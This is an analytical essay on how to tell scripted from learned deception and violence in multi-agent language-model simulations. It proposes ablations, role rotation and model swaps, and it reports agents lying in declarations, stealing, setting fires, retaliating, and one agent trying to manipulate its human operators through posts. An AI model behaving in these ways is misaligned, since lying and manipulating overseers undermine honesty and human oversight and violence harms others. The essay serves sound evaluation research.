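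An agent that lies despite a ban has disobeyed an instruction, but if there was no ban, the lie is evidence about how honest the model is by default. The Claude agents committed none of the acts that the script calls criminal, but they told more confirmed lies than any other agents, and lying is the only act in the table that no published rule forbids. They may have followed the written rules closely without extending them to conduct the rules didn't cover. Adding one sentence against lying and repeating the run would test this explanation.

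Other parts of the script encouraged some forms of deception. The prompt describes scientific exploration as the town's "richest calling", and Spark, the innovation leader, had instructions to achieve the highest rate of experiments in the city. When Anvil asked Spark to publish a false claim to see how the Claude world would react, it was proposing an experiment, which is what Spark's role demanded. But the role text does not mention false claims, so the agents chose that method themselves.

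### What the roles asked for

The software inserted a role text into each agent's prompt at every turn. Akkil and colleagues say the role influences how an agent sees its function but does not restrict what it can do. Several role texts go well beyond a job title. The table lists six of them with the agents' recorded offences in the mixed world. These counts come from the paper's breakdown of 237 offences and have the same uncertainties.

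| Agent and role | What the role text asks for | Model | Recorded offences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchor, conflict mediator | "manufacture productive conflict", with physical confrontations among the means | Gemini 3 Flash | 3 |
| Flora, resource strategist | Control the flow of credits and "build loyalty or destabilize rivals" | Gemini 3 Flash | 114 |
| Mira, behaviour analyst | Run social experiments and set up tests of trust | Gemini 3 Flash | 102 |
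| Blackbox, intelligence specialist | Gather information, then "trade it, expose it, or weaponize it" | Grok 4.1 Fast | 9 |
| Horizon, world explorer | "try everything available, push boundaries" | GPT-5-mini | 4 |
| Lovely, community anchor | Preserve history and act as the town's conscience | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 |

The violence does not seem to have come directly from the role texts. Anchor's title was conflict mediator, but it had orders to create conflict, and its role was the only one of the ten that mentioned physical confrontation. Yet it committed three offences, two of which were fires, while Flora and Mira, who had no instruction to use force, committed 216 between them. All three ran on the same model in the same town, so neither the model nor the shared rules can explain the difference.

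Anchor was less active than the other two, but that explains only part of the difference. Its offences made up 0.6% of its actions, which implies about 500 actions. At Flora's rate of 7.8%, it would have committed about 39 offences, and at Mira's rate of 3.1%, about 15. However, Anchor may have died or stopped acting early, and Flora's arson increased from 3 buildings on day 4 to 12 on day 12, so it would be fairer to compare only the days when all three were active. Anchor could also have followed its instructions peacefully, since the role text recommends proposals and billboard posts too.

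Role texts seem to have had a clearer effect on what agents fought about. In the Grok world, after Blackbox punched Anchor, Anchor punched back and promised to "punch the complacency out". Its role text calls complacency the enemy. Flora, whose role was to track stagnating agents and propose taxes, told Anchor that "tax evaders pay first" and stole its credits five minutes later. In the Claude world, Flora proposed a tax on inactive agents, and the town adopted it. The role apparently gave agents a subject and a vocabulary they could use in either a law or a robbery. But the role may not have caused the robbery, because an agent that was going to steal anyway could have used its role to justify the theft.

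The role text also matters for Mira's reported experiments on people. In their web account, Akkil and colleagues report that Mira began treating the human operators as experimental subjects and tested whether billboard posts could manipulate the operators' perceptions. They present this as an awareness of the simulation's limits that they "did not explicitly program". But they had told Mira to run social experiments and to aim for a model of behaviour accurate enough to "engineer specific outcomes". The prompt also told all agents to post on the billboard and promised secrets to uncover "in Emergence World and beyond".

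Mira extended the experiments from agents to humans, although the role text mentions only agents and the published prompt does not mention human operators. The role text is enough to explain why Mira experimented on others, but the extension to humans is unexpected and needs another explanation, which might lie in the model's training or in something Mira read on the internet.

The role of Genome, the agent scientist, is less conspicuous but bears on the claim of normative drift. Its instructions were to question its own core beliefs and persuade others to question theirs. Its success depended on documented proof that agents could "transcend their default patterns". Every world therefore had a resident whose job was to change how the others behaved. Because Genome was in every world, its role cannot explain the differences between them, and there is no published evidence that it influenced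 Kade. But a study of whether agents drift from their usual conduct should also include runs without such a resident.

Roles can limit behaviour even when agents are formally free to do anything. *Affordable Generative Agents* (2024) counted the types of activity that three agents in a simulated town produced over repeated runs. New types stopped appearing after many runs, and the paper concludes that agents produce believable behaviour only within a certain range, partly because they respond to the prompts they receive. The study used older models and only three agents, so it may understate the range of agents with 120 tools. It still suggests that the number of tools is a poor measure of how open-ended a simulation is.

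### Memory and software faults

Software can influence agents' behaviour even when nobody designed it to encourage harm. In *I apologize for my actions* (2025), N'yoma Diamond and Soumya Banerjee simulated the spread of true and false information among language-model agents. They observed deception, confrontation and expressions of regret, and identified two technical effects that altered agents' behaviour. One is "contextual eavesdropping", in which information leaks to an agent that should not have it. The other is "behavioural poisoning", in which an agent's sensitivity to certain statements changes its later behaviour.

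Both effects can look like strategy. Suppose one agent whispers to another that it has hidden ten credits, and a software error puts the whisper into a third agent's prompt. If the third agent then robs the first, the log seems to show spying or a betrayed confidence. With poisoning, an agent might become hostile to everyone after reading a single accusation, and an observer might think it had carefully judged the other agents.

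Eavesdropping is not always a fault in the simulation. *AgentLens* (2024), which presents a tool for tracing agents' behaviour through their logs, describes an agent named Sam Moore who knew about a Valentine's Day party without having discussed it with anyone. The trace showed that he formed the memory while writing his novel, when he overheard two other agents talking about the party, as a person might. Emergence World had tools for sharing memories and for requesting them from a nearby agent, so its agents could legitimately know things that nobody had told them aloud.

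To tell a leak from ordinary perception, the investigator has to trace how the information reached the agent. One method is to give one agent a unique made-up fact, such as the name of a nonexistent street, and search all other agents' prompts for it. If the name appears in a prompt and the log contains no conversation, post or shared memory that could have carried it, the software has leaked it. For suspected poisoning, the investigator can restore the simulation to an earlier point, delete the suspect statement and let the agent continue.

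Memory can also distort events without any leak. *Generative Agents* (2023) found that agents' most common errors included failing to retrieve relevant memories and adding invented details to the ones they had. An agent that has embellished a minor quarrel may retaliate for an attack that never took place. An investigator should check the log to confirm that the original injury happened before describing an act as revenge.

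A memory system might also give too much weight to negative events. Many designs rank memories by importance, and a fire is likely to rank above an uneventful lunch. An agent might have 100 recent memories, five of them hostile, and a prompt with room for only the ten most important. If all five hostile memories are included, they make up 5% of the agent's recent memories but half of those in its prompt. Its later suspicion of others would be a reasonable response to a distorted record. An investigator can detect this by comparing the share of hostile events in the full log with their share in the prompts.

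The published material does not show whether Emergence World had this bias, but several features of its memory make it worth checking. Each prompt grouped the agent's relationships under headings that included "Complicated" and "Tensions", with a level of trust and a reason for each. Agents could also record beliefs in a section called the soul, whose contents were to "override all other context". The designers told agents to use it rarely and only for their deepest convictions. But if an agent recorded a grudge there, it would appear in every later prompt and take priority over everything else, including the statement that violence is criminal.

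The way the software offered tools could have a similar effect. About 40 tools, including those for punching and intimidation, appeared when an agent's recent reasoning suggested they were relevant. If angry reasoning made the punching tool appear, agents would see it most often when they were most likely to use it. Akkil and colleagues do not explain how the software determined relevance. With a log of the tools offered at each turn, an investigator could distinguish agents that declined to punch from agents that were not offered the tool.

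Some of the wording that agents read is also missing from the paper. The template shows where the software inserted emergency messages when a need became critically low, but it omits their text. An agent about to run out of energy would have read these messages when theft was most useful to it. The template also has a place for each agent's personality traits, but the appendix doesn't list them. Another line tells the agent which model powers its "brain", so otherwise identical prompts differed between worlds in at least this way. This difference could affect behavior, because a model trained on descriptions of its own reputation could act in line with them.

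### The designers' defence

Akkil and colleagues openly describe the temptations they scripted. They write that the three criminal tools exist "to create genuine moral dilemmas", and that they wanted to see whether agents would use the tools and how others would respond. The absence of violence in the Claude world is evidence of restraint only because its ten agents could have punched, stolen or burned at any time during the 15 days.

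That world also shows that the script did not make violence inevitable. Its agents had the same role texts, promise of influence and warning of death as those in the Gemini and Grok worlds. They also had the same peaceful alternatives, including an instruction to do what was best for the community as well as for themselves.

The designers can add that agents outside simulations also act on prompts, tools and incentives that someone else has written. A company might give a purchasing agent access to payments, a savings target and a rule against misleading suppliers. If the agent then misled a supplier, the means and motive supplied by the company would not excuse the deception. Akkil and colleagues argue that agents in use will meet incentives that nobody anticipated during testing. If so, a test that gave agents no incentive to misbehave would be less realistic.

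This is a good defence of including the tools. It supports the conclusion that some models commit forbidden acts when a script makes them available and partly rewards them, but not the stronger language in the web account, where Akkil and colleagues describe agents "finding ways to circumvent or violate intended guardrails". Agents that punched, stole or burned violated stated rules, but they had nothing to circumvent, because they called tools that the designers had supplied and the software carried out the commands.

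The defence also holds only if the agents faced a dilemma, which requires that the outcome matter to them somehow. *Same Method, Different Task* (2026) argues that cooperation and defection exist only where an agent could do better for itself by acting against the group, and that language-model agents in general have nothing at stake. Emergence World's designers tried to create stakes through credits and death. The GPT-5-mini agents read the same warning about death as the other agents but did not take the steps that would have saved them. This is consistent with the threat meaning nothing to them, but agents that wanted to survive and planned badly could also have died. An audit can establish that the script contained a threat or a reward, but not that it motivated the agents.

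The three tools also differ in how well they fit the defence. Theft is a real dilemma on paper, because an agent that steals gains energy but breaks the law and angers a neighbour. Arson gives the agent nothing it needs, and the tool's description suggests revenge and chaos as motives instead. A company that let an agent delete files would not normally add that the command suits a destructive character. The description could state only what a fire does, how long the building stays closed and that arson is illegal. That would keep the opportunity and the prohibition but remove the suggested motive.

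## Changing one element at a time

An audit of the script identifies elements that might cause deception or violence, such as a promise of influence for punching or a tool description that suggests revenge. To test one of these elements, an investigator repeats the simulation with only that element changed and compares the results. If the element is removed, the test is called an ablation.

Keeping everything else the same takes some care. Emergence World supplied its towns with live weather and news and let agents search the internet, so a town rerun a month later with a new script would also get different news. Akkil and colleagues note that operators can switch these feeds off. Language models' answers also vary from run to run, so each version of the script needs to be run in several worlds.

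### The controls and what their results mean

| Control | If the behaviour continues | If the behaviour fades or moves |
|---|---|---|
| Delete a sentence | Agents did not need it, though another part of the script may do the same job | The sentence was necessary in this set-up |
| Remove a tool | Agents found other means, which suggests an aim that the tool served | The tool was the opportunity or the invitation |
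| Give tools neutral names | Agents chose the act for its effects | The name suggested the act |
| Paraphrase the prompt | The behaviour does not depend on one wording | The result belongs to a phrase |
| Rotate the roles | A model offends in whatever role it holds | Offences follow the role from model to model |
| Swap the model | The script can produce the behaviour in both models | The original model contributed something |
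| Use random or rule-based agents | The rules of the game can produce the pattern without a language model | The pattern needs something the language model adds |

Removing a tool necessarily ends the act it performs, so the useful evidence is what agents do instead. If agents steal, threaten and vote to remove rivals more often once the punching tool is gone, they were probably pursuing a quarrel and switched to other means.

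Deleting one part of a prompt can mislead when another part encourages the same act. Suppose that the promise of influence and the word "punch" in the tool list are each enough to start fights. Deleting only one leaves the rate of fighting unchanged, so neither appears to have an effect. The investigator has to delete them together as well as separately. Deleting a sentence also shortens the prompt, so it is fairer to replace it with a neutral sentence of similar length.

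Giving a violent tool a neutral name can make agents use it more or less often. The word "punch" suggests an act, but it also evokes what a model has learned about not hitting people. If agents use the tool more often when it is called "contact_agent", they were holding back because of the old name. The investigator should first check that agents understand what the renamed tool does, since an agent that hurts others by accident has not chosen violence. Changing the whole story around the actions is a larger test, useful for assessing claims about emotion.

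Paraphrasing a prompt shows how much results vary with wording alone, and an effect should be larger than that variation before it deserves attention. In an invented example, three neutral prompts with the same meaning produce 2, 4 and 6 violations per 1,000 actions, and one prompt that invites violations produces 5. Compared with only the first neutral prompt, the invitation would seem to more than double the rate, but the neutral prompts differ by even more among themselves. Both the neutral and the inviting versions therefore need several paraphrases.

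An agent that picks tools at random provides a baseline that is easy to overlook. If it chose uniformly from 120 tools, it would call one of the three criminal tools in 2.5% of its actions. In single-model towns, Emergence World's Gemini and Grok agents had violation rates about twice that. In the all-Claude world, Kade made no criminal calls in 1,826 actions, whereas a random agent would make about 46. These comparisons are rough because the software offers only some tools at a time and a theft fails if nobody is nearby. Running ten random agents in the real software would give the proper figure and take little compute.

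### Lying in a sustainability game

*Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (Bhandary, Carucci and colleagues, 2026) includes several of these controls, which makes them easier to judge. The study, produced at a five-day workshop in June 2026, used a game in which 20 agents compete while using up a shared environment. GPT-5-mini drove every language-model agent.

Each agent starts with five black blocks (polluting industry), ten green blocks (clean industry) and five red blocks (military force). A shared stock of brown blocks represents the biosphere. Black blocks consume the brown stock every turn, and so do any red blocks that an agent's green blocks don't offset. If the stock runs out, everyone loses. Otherwise the game ends after 40 turns or when one agent has eliminated all the others.

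An agent can attack one target per turn, and it wins if it has more red blocks than the target. Both sides lose as many red blocks as the target had, and the winner takes one industrial block for each red block it has left. An attacker with eight red blocks that defeats a target with five would keep three and take up to three industrial blocks. An agent with no industrial blocks left is out of the game. Each agent has about five neighbours in a random network.

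The researchers varied four elements of the prompt:

- **Neighbour information:** the agent sees how many blocks each neighbour holds.
- **Declarations:** the agent can tell its neighbours whom it will attack next turn, if anyone.
- **Permission to lie:** the prompt states that the agent may lie in its declarations.
- **Reputation memory:** the agent sees how often each neighbour's past declarations matched its actions.

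They first ran every combination of these elements once at each of six starting levels of the biosphere, a factorial design with 96 runs. In 39 of the 48 runs without neighbour information, the biosphere ended up exhausted, so the second set of runs kept neighbour information on and used only the three richest starting levels.

| Element | Measure | Off | On |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbour information | Biosphere left at the end | 3.5% | 22.6% |
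| Neighbour information | Survival rate of agents | 55% | 55% |
| Declarations | Runs in which the biosphere ran out | 40% | 7% |
| Declarations | Biosphere left at the end | 26% | 42% |
| Declarations | Survival rate of agents | 65% | 35% |
| Declarations | Attacks per run | 303 | 334 |
| Permission to lie | Declarations that did not match the next action | 44% | 65% |
| Permission to lie | Declarations of one target followed by an attack on another | 17% | 34% |

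Neighbour information also nearly tripled the number of attacks. Agents that could see their neighbours' forces knew whom they could beat. Much of the aggression therefore depended on what the designers let agents see, but someone reading the log of a single run with this element on might have concluded that the model itself was aggressive.

The comparison for declarations changes more than one element. The "off" runs had neither declarations nor anything that depends on them, while the "on" runs include versions with permission to lie and reputation memory. A cleaner comparison is between the "off" runs and the runs that added only declarations. With only declarations added, 40% of the biosphere remained and 26% of agents survived, so declarations still helped the biosphere and hurt individual agents. The pooled figure of 42% is harder to explain, since the four versions with declarations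 averaged 40%, 46%, 54% and 61%. The versions may have had unequal numbers of runs, or the researchers may have averaged them differently.

Permission to lie and reputation memory each increased the share of the biosphere that remained. Permission to lie raised the share from 40% to 46% without reputation memory, and from 54% to 61% with it. The two effects roughly add up, so changing one element at a time would have given nearly the right answer here. Permission to lie also raised the number of attacks per run, from 312–321 to about 345.

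### How much of it was lying

Bhandary and colleagues report in their abstract that deception emerged without permission, and that permission mainly increased bluffing (announcing an attack and then not attacking) and diversion (announcing one target and attacking another). They matched about 18,700 declarations with the actions that followed. Permission mainly increased diversion, which accounts for 17 points of the 21-point rise in false declarations, so bluffing can have added only about four.

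"Without permission" means only that the prompt left out the statement that lying was allowed. As the study describes its conditions, none prohibited lying, so the false declarations broke no rule. A third version of the prompt that forbids false declarations would show whether agents also lie despite a ban.

A more serious problem is that the study counts any mismatch between a declaration and the next action as a lie, even though circumstances can change between the two. An agent may sincerely plan to attack a neighbour, see that the neighbour has since built more red blocks, and attack someone weaker instead. The study would record a diversion, but the agent did not lie under the intentional definition of deception, because it believed its declaration when it made it.

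A further control could separate changed plans from lies. Agents would write down their next attack in the same words, but privately. If 44% of these private plans also failed to match the next action, the same rate in public plans would reflect poor planning. If the private plans were much more accurate, agents were changing what they wrote because others would read it. A random baseline would also help, because an agent that named one of five neighbours at random and then attacked one of the five at random would appear to lie 80% of the time.

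Only 0.4% to 2% of declarations were what the researchers call backstabs, in which an agent promised peace and then attacked. The researchers suggest that fear of retaliation may be one reason for this apparent restraint. But these percentages are shares of all declarations, and measuring restraint requires the share of peace promises that agents broke. If agents promised peace in only 4% of declarations, a backstabbing rate of 2% would mean that they broke half of their promises.

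### The rule-based baseline and the false premise

The study's rule-based agents follow fixed preferences. Seven numbers determine how an agent uses its industry, and three determine how readily it attacks, how much risk it takes and what kind of target it prefers. The researchers drew these numbers at random and gave every agent in a run the same ones. For each language-model run, they then looked for the 1% of rule-based runs with the most similar resource levels and attack rate.

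The best-matching rule-based agents reproduced the broad course of the language-model runs but not how those runs changed with the prompt. Broad trends in resources and attacks are therefore weak evidence of strategic reasoning, since agents with ten fixed numbers can produce them. The match also comes partly from the search, because picking the best 1% of a large random sample would produce some resemblance to many different outcomes. The rule-based agents have no rule for making declarations, so they provide no baseline for lying.

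The prompt for every language-model agent included the false claim that using green energy would create new brown blocks, when it could only slow the loss of existing ones. Bhandary and colleagues call this gaslighting and compare it to misleading environmental claims by companies. They never ran the game with a true description.

This doesn't undermine the effect of permission, because the false premise was present whether permission was on or off, but it limits the broader claim that lying emerges in such games. Agents that expect the biosphere to recover may see less need for restraint, attack more, and have more plans to hide or abandon. The study's title presents its evidence as coming from "gaslighting AI agents", but no run shows whether the gaslighting affected lying.

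One further experiment gives indirect evidence by adding a line to the prompt that states how many brown blocks remain. The agents played five games with and without this line, at both a low and a high starting level. False declarations stayed between 65% and 70% in all four conditions, although diversions became rarer and bluffs more common. So accurate information about the stock did not reduce lying. But an agent can know how many blocks remain and still believe that it can make more. The missing experiment would independently vary whether agents are told the truth about regeneration and whether they are permitted to lie.

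One result of the same experiment contradicts the abstract's claim that information about the biosphere reduces depletion. At the high starting level, the share of the biosphere left was 73% without the added line and 57% with it. According to the results section, agents consumed more freely once they knew the stock was safe.

Without permission to deceive, GPT-5-mini made false declarations in 44% of cases here, but the classifier flagged no deception in Emergence World's GPT-5-mini town. The two studies define deception differently, and the sustainability game invites agents that are at war to announce their next attack. A model's rate of lying therefore applies only to the situation and definition used to measure it, not to other simulations.

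### Swapping the models in Emergence World

Akkil and colleagues say that only the underlying model varied between their worlds. They compare how often each model's agents committed violations in the world where every agent ran on that model and in the mixed world.

| Model | Violations per 100 actions, own world | Violations per 100 actions, mixed world |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 5.3 | 4.2 |
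| Grok 4.1 Fast | 4.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 0.04 |

The researchers attribute Grok's striking drop to the influence of a "low-violation majority" in the mixed world, but they later praise the two Claude agents for working constructively while exposed to a "high-violation majority". Both phrases describe the same ten agents. The first is more accurate by head count, because two agents committed 91% of the offences in the paper's breakdown.

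The change in roles could also explain the difference. The Grok world had Grok agents in all ten roles. In the mixed world, Grok agents held only three: agent scientist, capability architect and intelligence specialist. Gemini agents were the conflict mediator, resource strategist and behaviour analyst. Rates can differ widely between roles even within one model and one town. Among the mixed world's Gemini agents, they ranged from 0.6% to 7.8%. If Grok's violence came mostly from roles that it no longer held, its rate would have dropped even without any influence from its neighbours.

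Anyone with the full Grok log could test this without running a new simulation, by calculating the rate for the same three roles in the Grok world. If it was also about 0.4% there, those roles' rate did not drop. One of the three, the intelligence specialist Blackbox, threw the first punch in the Grok world and had a rate of 1.4% in the mixed world.

The rates also cover different periods, because the Grok world lasted only about four days while the mixed world's rate covers up to 15. The classifier's daily totals allow a rough comparison over the first four days, when the Grok world had 315 flags, the Gemini world 131 and the GPT-5-mini world 19. If each model had contributed to the mixed world in proportion to its number of agents, that world would have had about 138 flags, but it had 47. These flags overcount crime, and the calculation ignores roles, but it suggests that the different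 periods don't fully explain the drop and that something about the mixed world probably made its early days calmer.

Swapping the model also swapped several other things:

- The identifier for the all-Grok world specifies a non-reasoning version, which answers without a separate reasoning step. None of the other models' identifiers has such a label. A Grok agent's readiness to punch might reflect this setting as much as its training.
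- The list of models for the mixed world names Grok without the "non-reasoning" label. This is probably an abbreviation, because the list shortens the Claude and Gemini identifiers too. If it is not, the two Grok rates come from different settings.
- Each model used its vendor's default temperature, which controls how much its answers vary, and its default limit on how much text it can take in.
- The line of the prompt that names the agent's model changed too. An investigator could delete it, or tell half of the agents that they run on a different model, to see whether the label alone changes conduct.

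The researchers also argue that the rates depend on an agent's model rather than its role. They cite Kade, the risk researcher, whose rate was 0.07% as a Claude agent in the mixed world and 3.6% as a Grok agent in the Grok world. This comparison holds the role constant but changes the neighbours along with the model, because the Grok version of Kade lived among nine other Grok agents that were already fighting. Placing one Grok agent in a Claude town, and one Claude agent in a Grok town, would separate the effect of an agent's own model from that of its neighbours.

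The investigator can rotate the roles among the agents. If each role moves by one slot from run to run, every slot in the mixed town will have held every role once after ten runs. Flora's role, resource strategist, would then go to Claude, Grok and GPT-5-mini agents as well as Gemini ones. If the role caused the arson, the resource strategist would burn buildings whichever model held the role.

### Kade and the claim of normative drift

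Kade, the main individual example of normative drift, committed no violations in 1,826 actions in the Claude world and three in 4,122 actions in the mixed world. The first check is whether the difference between zero and three is large enough to need an explanation.

If Kade's underlying violation rate was the same in both worlds and each violation was independent, any one violation had a 69% chance of happening in the mixed world, where 69% of Kade's 5,948 actions took place. The probability that all three happened there by chance would be (4,122 / 5,948)³, or about 0.33. If the threat does not count, as under the paper's definition of crime, only the two thefts remain and the probability rises to 0.48.

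Including all the Claude agents changes the answer. The two in the mixed world committed the same three violations in 8,168 actions, and the ten in the Claude world committed none. Akkil and colleagues do not give the total number of actions in the Claude world. If the other nine agents were as active as Kade, the total was about 18,260, and the probability that all three violations would fall in the mixed world by chance is about 0.03. A higher total would make that probability smaller. By the usual standard of 0.05, the difference between the worlds looks real.

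But this result depends on the three violations being independent, and they were not. Kade committed all of them on one day, against one agent that had burned Kade's home twice, so they are better described as one episode. The probability that a single episode would fall in the mixed world is 0.69 for Kade's actions and about 0.31 for all the Claude agents' actions, so neither result is unusual. The calculation for all the Claude agents also compares two roles with ten, just as the Grok comparison compares three with ten.

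If Kade's conduct did change, provocation would explain the change even if Kade's norms stayed the same. Nobody burned Kade's home in the Claude world, so we can't tell from its clean record there how it would have responded to arson. Kade stole both times from Flora, the arsonist, whereas an agent that had adopted its neighbours' norms might also have robbed bystanders. Lovely, the other Claude agent, lived in the same town and committed no violations in 4,046 actions. So living among offenders was not enough to change a Claude agent's conduct in this run, though Lovely had a gentler role and may have suffered less.

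Two more towns could help test whether provocation or normative drift explains Kade's behavior. In one, all the residents are Claude agents except a rule-based arsonist that burns Kade's home on fixed days and does nothing else. In the other, agents constantly rob and attack one another, but the software prevents them from harming Kade or its home. If Kade retaliates in the first town and stays peaceful in the second, provocation is the better explanation. If it starts to steal in the second town, where nobody has harmed it, that would strongly support the claim of normative drift. Swapping Kade's and Lovely's roles in both towns would show whether the instruction to take risks matters.

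Akkil and colleagues conclude from the episode that a model with no violations in a cooperative population "will produce retaliatory violations" in a population with different norms. The evidence supports only the claim that such a model can do so, and it comes from one agent that had lost its home. The finding is still useful because a safety test in a peaceful town would not have revealed this behavior.

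### When the text and the model act together

When both the prompt and the model affect violence, there may be no single answer to how much of it each one caused. In an invented example, models A and B each run in two towns, one with a prompt that invites violence and one with neutral wording. The numbers are violations per 100 actions.

| | Inviting text | Neutral text |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 5.0 | 0.5 |
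| Model B | 0 | 0 |

The inviting text adds 4.5 violations for model A and none for model B. The two elements interact, meaning that the effect of one depends on the other. An investigator who tested the text only on model B would conclude that it is harmless. One who compared the models only under neutral text would find a difference of 0.5 violations and greatly underestimate the danger of model A.

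The Shapley value, a game theory method for dividing a joint result among its contributors, is one way to split the 5.0. It averages each element's contribution over every order in which the elements could be added, starting from model B with neutral text, where the rate is 0.

- **Text first:** the inviting text adds 0 to model B, and changing to model A then adds 5.0.
- **Model first:** changing to model A adds 0.5, and the inviting text then adds 4.5.

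The text's average contribution is (0 + 4.5) / 2 = 2.25, and the model's is (5.0 + 0.5) / 2 = 2.75. The contributions add up to 5.0, and the method treats both elements alike. Someone could easily report from these figures that the model caused 55% of the violence.

That percentage depends on which model is compared with model A. Suppose the investigator had used model C instead of model B, and model C had a rate of 4.0 under the inviting text and 0.4 under the neutral text. The difference to explain would be 4.6, and the same method would assign 4.05 of it to the text and 0.55 to the model. The model's share would fall from 55% to 12%, even though model A and its behaviour are unchanged.

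The four rates are more useful in practice than the shares. A company committed to model A can remove 4.5 of the 5.0 violations by rewriting the prompt, and one that cannot change the prompt can remove all of them by switching to model B. Each would be right to call the part it can change a cause. Neither could say what share of a particular punch came from the prompt, because almost every punch in this example needed both the prompt and model A.

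Full factorial designs grow quickly, since each two-way choice doubles the number of combinations. Four choices need 16 versions of the simulation and seven need 128, before any repeats. A reasonable compromise is to test many elements one at a time in a town where the behaviour is common, and then run every combination of the few that made a difference, along with any pair that could substitute for each other.

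### Removing hidden human authors

A person can also influence a simulated population while it runs. Moltbook, a discussion site for AI agents that opened in January 2026, became famous for posts in which agents founded a religion and declared hostility towards humanity. In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Li (2026) tried to find out which posts humans had influenced.

Most of the agents ran on OpenClaw, software that wakes an agent at regular intervals, typically every four hours or more. Li reasoned that an agent left alone would post at steady intervals, while a person prompting it would make them irregular. To measure this, he divided the standard deviation of the intervals between an account's posts by their average. An agent that posts after gaps of 4, 4, 5 and 3 hours scores about 0.18. One with gaps of 1, 1, 1 and 13 hours has the same average but scores 1.3.

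Li classified 15.3% of the 9,838 accounts with at least five posts as autonomous (scores below 0.5) and 54.8% as human-influenced (scores above 1.0). He then traced six famous themes to the first accounts to post them, none of which was clearly autonomous. In the abstract, he attributes four of the six to accounts with irregular timing, but he lists only three in the results.

The fourth is hostility to humans, the theme that matters most for claims about violence. The first account to post on it scored 0.88, in the ambiguous range. Li attributes the theme to human influence mainly because such posts fell from 0.43% to 0.06% of the total after a security breach took the site offline for 44 hours. But agents' talk of "my human" also fell nearly fourfold, and Li attributes that theme to the site's own suggested topics. Also, 75% of the early autonomous accounts never posted again, so a theme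 could fade because autonomous agents had left.

The timing method has little independent support. Li found no association between timing and his measures of promotional content and account ownership, so he relies on the shutdown to validate the method. In one passage, he writes that human-influenced accounts returned first because autonomous agents had to wait for their operators to notice the outage and log them in again. In another, he writes that autonomous agents resumed first because they needed no manual attention. The figures behind these passages cover different periods, the first six hours and the first few days, but the explanations conflict.

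Irregular timing can also have causes other than a person. *Autoreflection* (2026) lists replies to mentions, automatic retries, usage limits and a laptop shutting down. In *Form Without Function* (2026), 99 of the 100 most active persistent agents had irregular timing, yet they acted far too fast for a person, with typical gaps of less than four minutes. This shows that irregular timing alone cannot identify a human author, but it does not refute Li's percentages, because Li used only posts and this analysis also included comments.

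Regular timing does not rule out human influence either. As *When Agents Talk* (2026) explains, owners write the files that determine an agent's beliefs, manner and topics, so an owner can configure an agent to manipulate others and leave it to post on schedule. *Behavioral Transfer in AI Agents* (2026) compared 10,659 agents with their owners' Twitter posts and found weak but widespread similarities in topics, tone and style. The correlation was 0.17 for talk of cryptocurrency and 0.03 for anger. Similar correlations appeared among agents with no public profile text, so profile text alone does not explain the resemblance.

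Moltbook's hostile posts are therefore poor evidence that agents develop hostility by interacting, though they do not prove that humans wrote them either. Li's study shows that an observer needs to know who could write to the system, since anyone with an agent's access key could post in its name.

Researchers running their own simulations can control this, but some tools make human influence harder to see. *AgentDynEx* (Ma, Sahni and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that checks a simulation every minute and "nudges" it if it stalls. The system can move an agent to another room or make an agent speak by writing the event directly into the simulation's database, and the other agents perceive the event as real. In a simulated classroom, for example, it can insert a reminder from the professor that students must submit their homework aloud.

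Nudges are useful because only six of 28 simulations finished successfully in an initial test without them. In one, the agents spent the rest of the run discussing a bird. Ma and colleagues also argue that a nudge leaves agents free to choose their response. But a nudge still counts as part of the script when deciding whether behavior was learned or scripted. If the system moves an agent into a room with its rival and a fight follows, the log shows the agent walking up to an enemy and attacking, even though the system made the move.

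The log should therefore record whether each event came from an agent, from the software or from a person. The investigator can then repeat the run with interventions switched off. If the fights continue, the nudges did not cause them. If the simulation stalls before any agents meet, the investigator can keep the nudges but send agents to rooms chosen at random, and compare how often fights follow in the two versions.

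## Varying scarcity

In its strongest form, the resource-pressure explanation applies to any kind of agent. If agents need something that runs out, and one can take it from another with little effort or risk, then the taker benefits. Training would reinforce the habit in a neural network, and a language model could work out the advantage from its prompt. On this view, agents turn to theft and violence when supplies are short, whatever story the designers give them, and have little reason to when supplies are plentiful. An investigator can test this by changing the supply while keeping the story the same.

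### The dose-response test

An investigator can test whether scarcity causes deception and violence by running a simulation at several levels of supply while keeping the model, roles, tools and wording the same. If scarcity is the cause, this harm should be most frequent when supplies are shortest and become less frequent as they grow. Any harm that remains when every agent has plenty needs another explanation.

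Investigators need to test at least three levels of scarcity to see the shape of its effect on harm, since two can show only a difference. Harm may rise steadily as supplies shrink, or jump at the point where they no longer cover everyone's needs. Theft may fall again at the most extreme level, because there is nothing left to steal. Investigators should write down the shape they expect before running the simulation, since almost any curve can look reasonable afterwards.

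The scarcity levels should lie on both sides of the point where supply meets demand. *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026), a study of language-model agents that overuse a shared energy supply, locates this point with two controls, one with abundant energy and one at the threshold. It also calculates what a planner acting for the whole group could achieve, to check that sustainable use is possible. Studies of violence need the same check, because if the supply cannot keep every agent alive, attacking may be an agent's only way to survive, and an attack is then weaker evidence of its readiness to harm others.

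The investigator also has to confirm that a smaller supply made agents worse off. *The Energy Society* describes an experiment that limited what agents could earn by halving the number of jobs per round from 12 to 6. But two of the five agents took on more hard jobs and handled them more successfully. They also spent less energy on deciding what to do, in one case 42.0 units instead of 73.7, perhaps because they had fewer jobs to compare. Peaceful behaviour from those two agents would not count against the resource-pressure explanation, because the shortage hardly hurt them.

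### The Gathering game

*Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) applies this test to trained agents. In its Gathering game, two players move around a grid and collect apples, which are worth one point each and grow back after a fixed time. Players can also fire a beam, and two hits remove a rival from the game for a while. Firing earns no points, so the only reason to remove a rival is to collect apples without competition.

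The researchers varied how quickly apples grew back and how long a removed player stayed out. They trained agents for 40 million steps in each version and measured aggression by how often a player fired while both were in the game. Agents became highly aggressive where apples were scarce or removal lasted a long time, and less aggressive otherwise. When apples grew back so fast that one player could not collect them all, removing the rival brought no benefit, and the agents did not learn to attack.

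This aggression was learned, because the agents began by acting at random and nobody wrote a rule for when to fire. The environment also produced it, because the same training procedure made agents aggressive when apples were scarce and more peaceful when apples were plentiful. Evidence that a behavior was learned therefore doesn't rule out resource pressure as a cause. The designers also contributed by giving the agents a beam but no way to trade, share or make promises.

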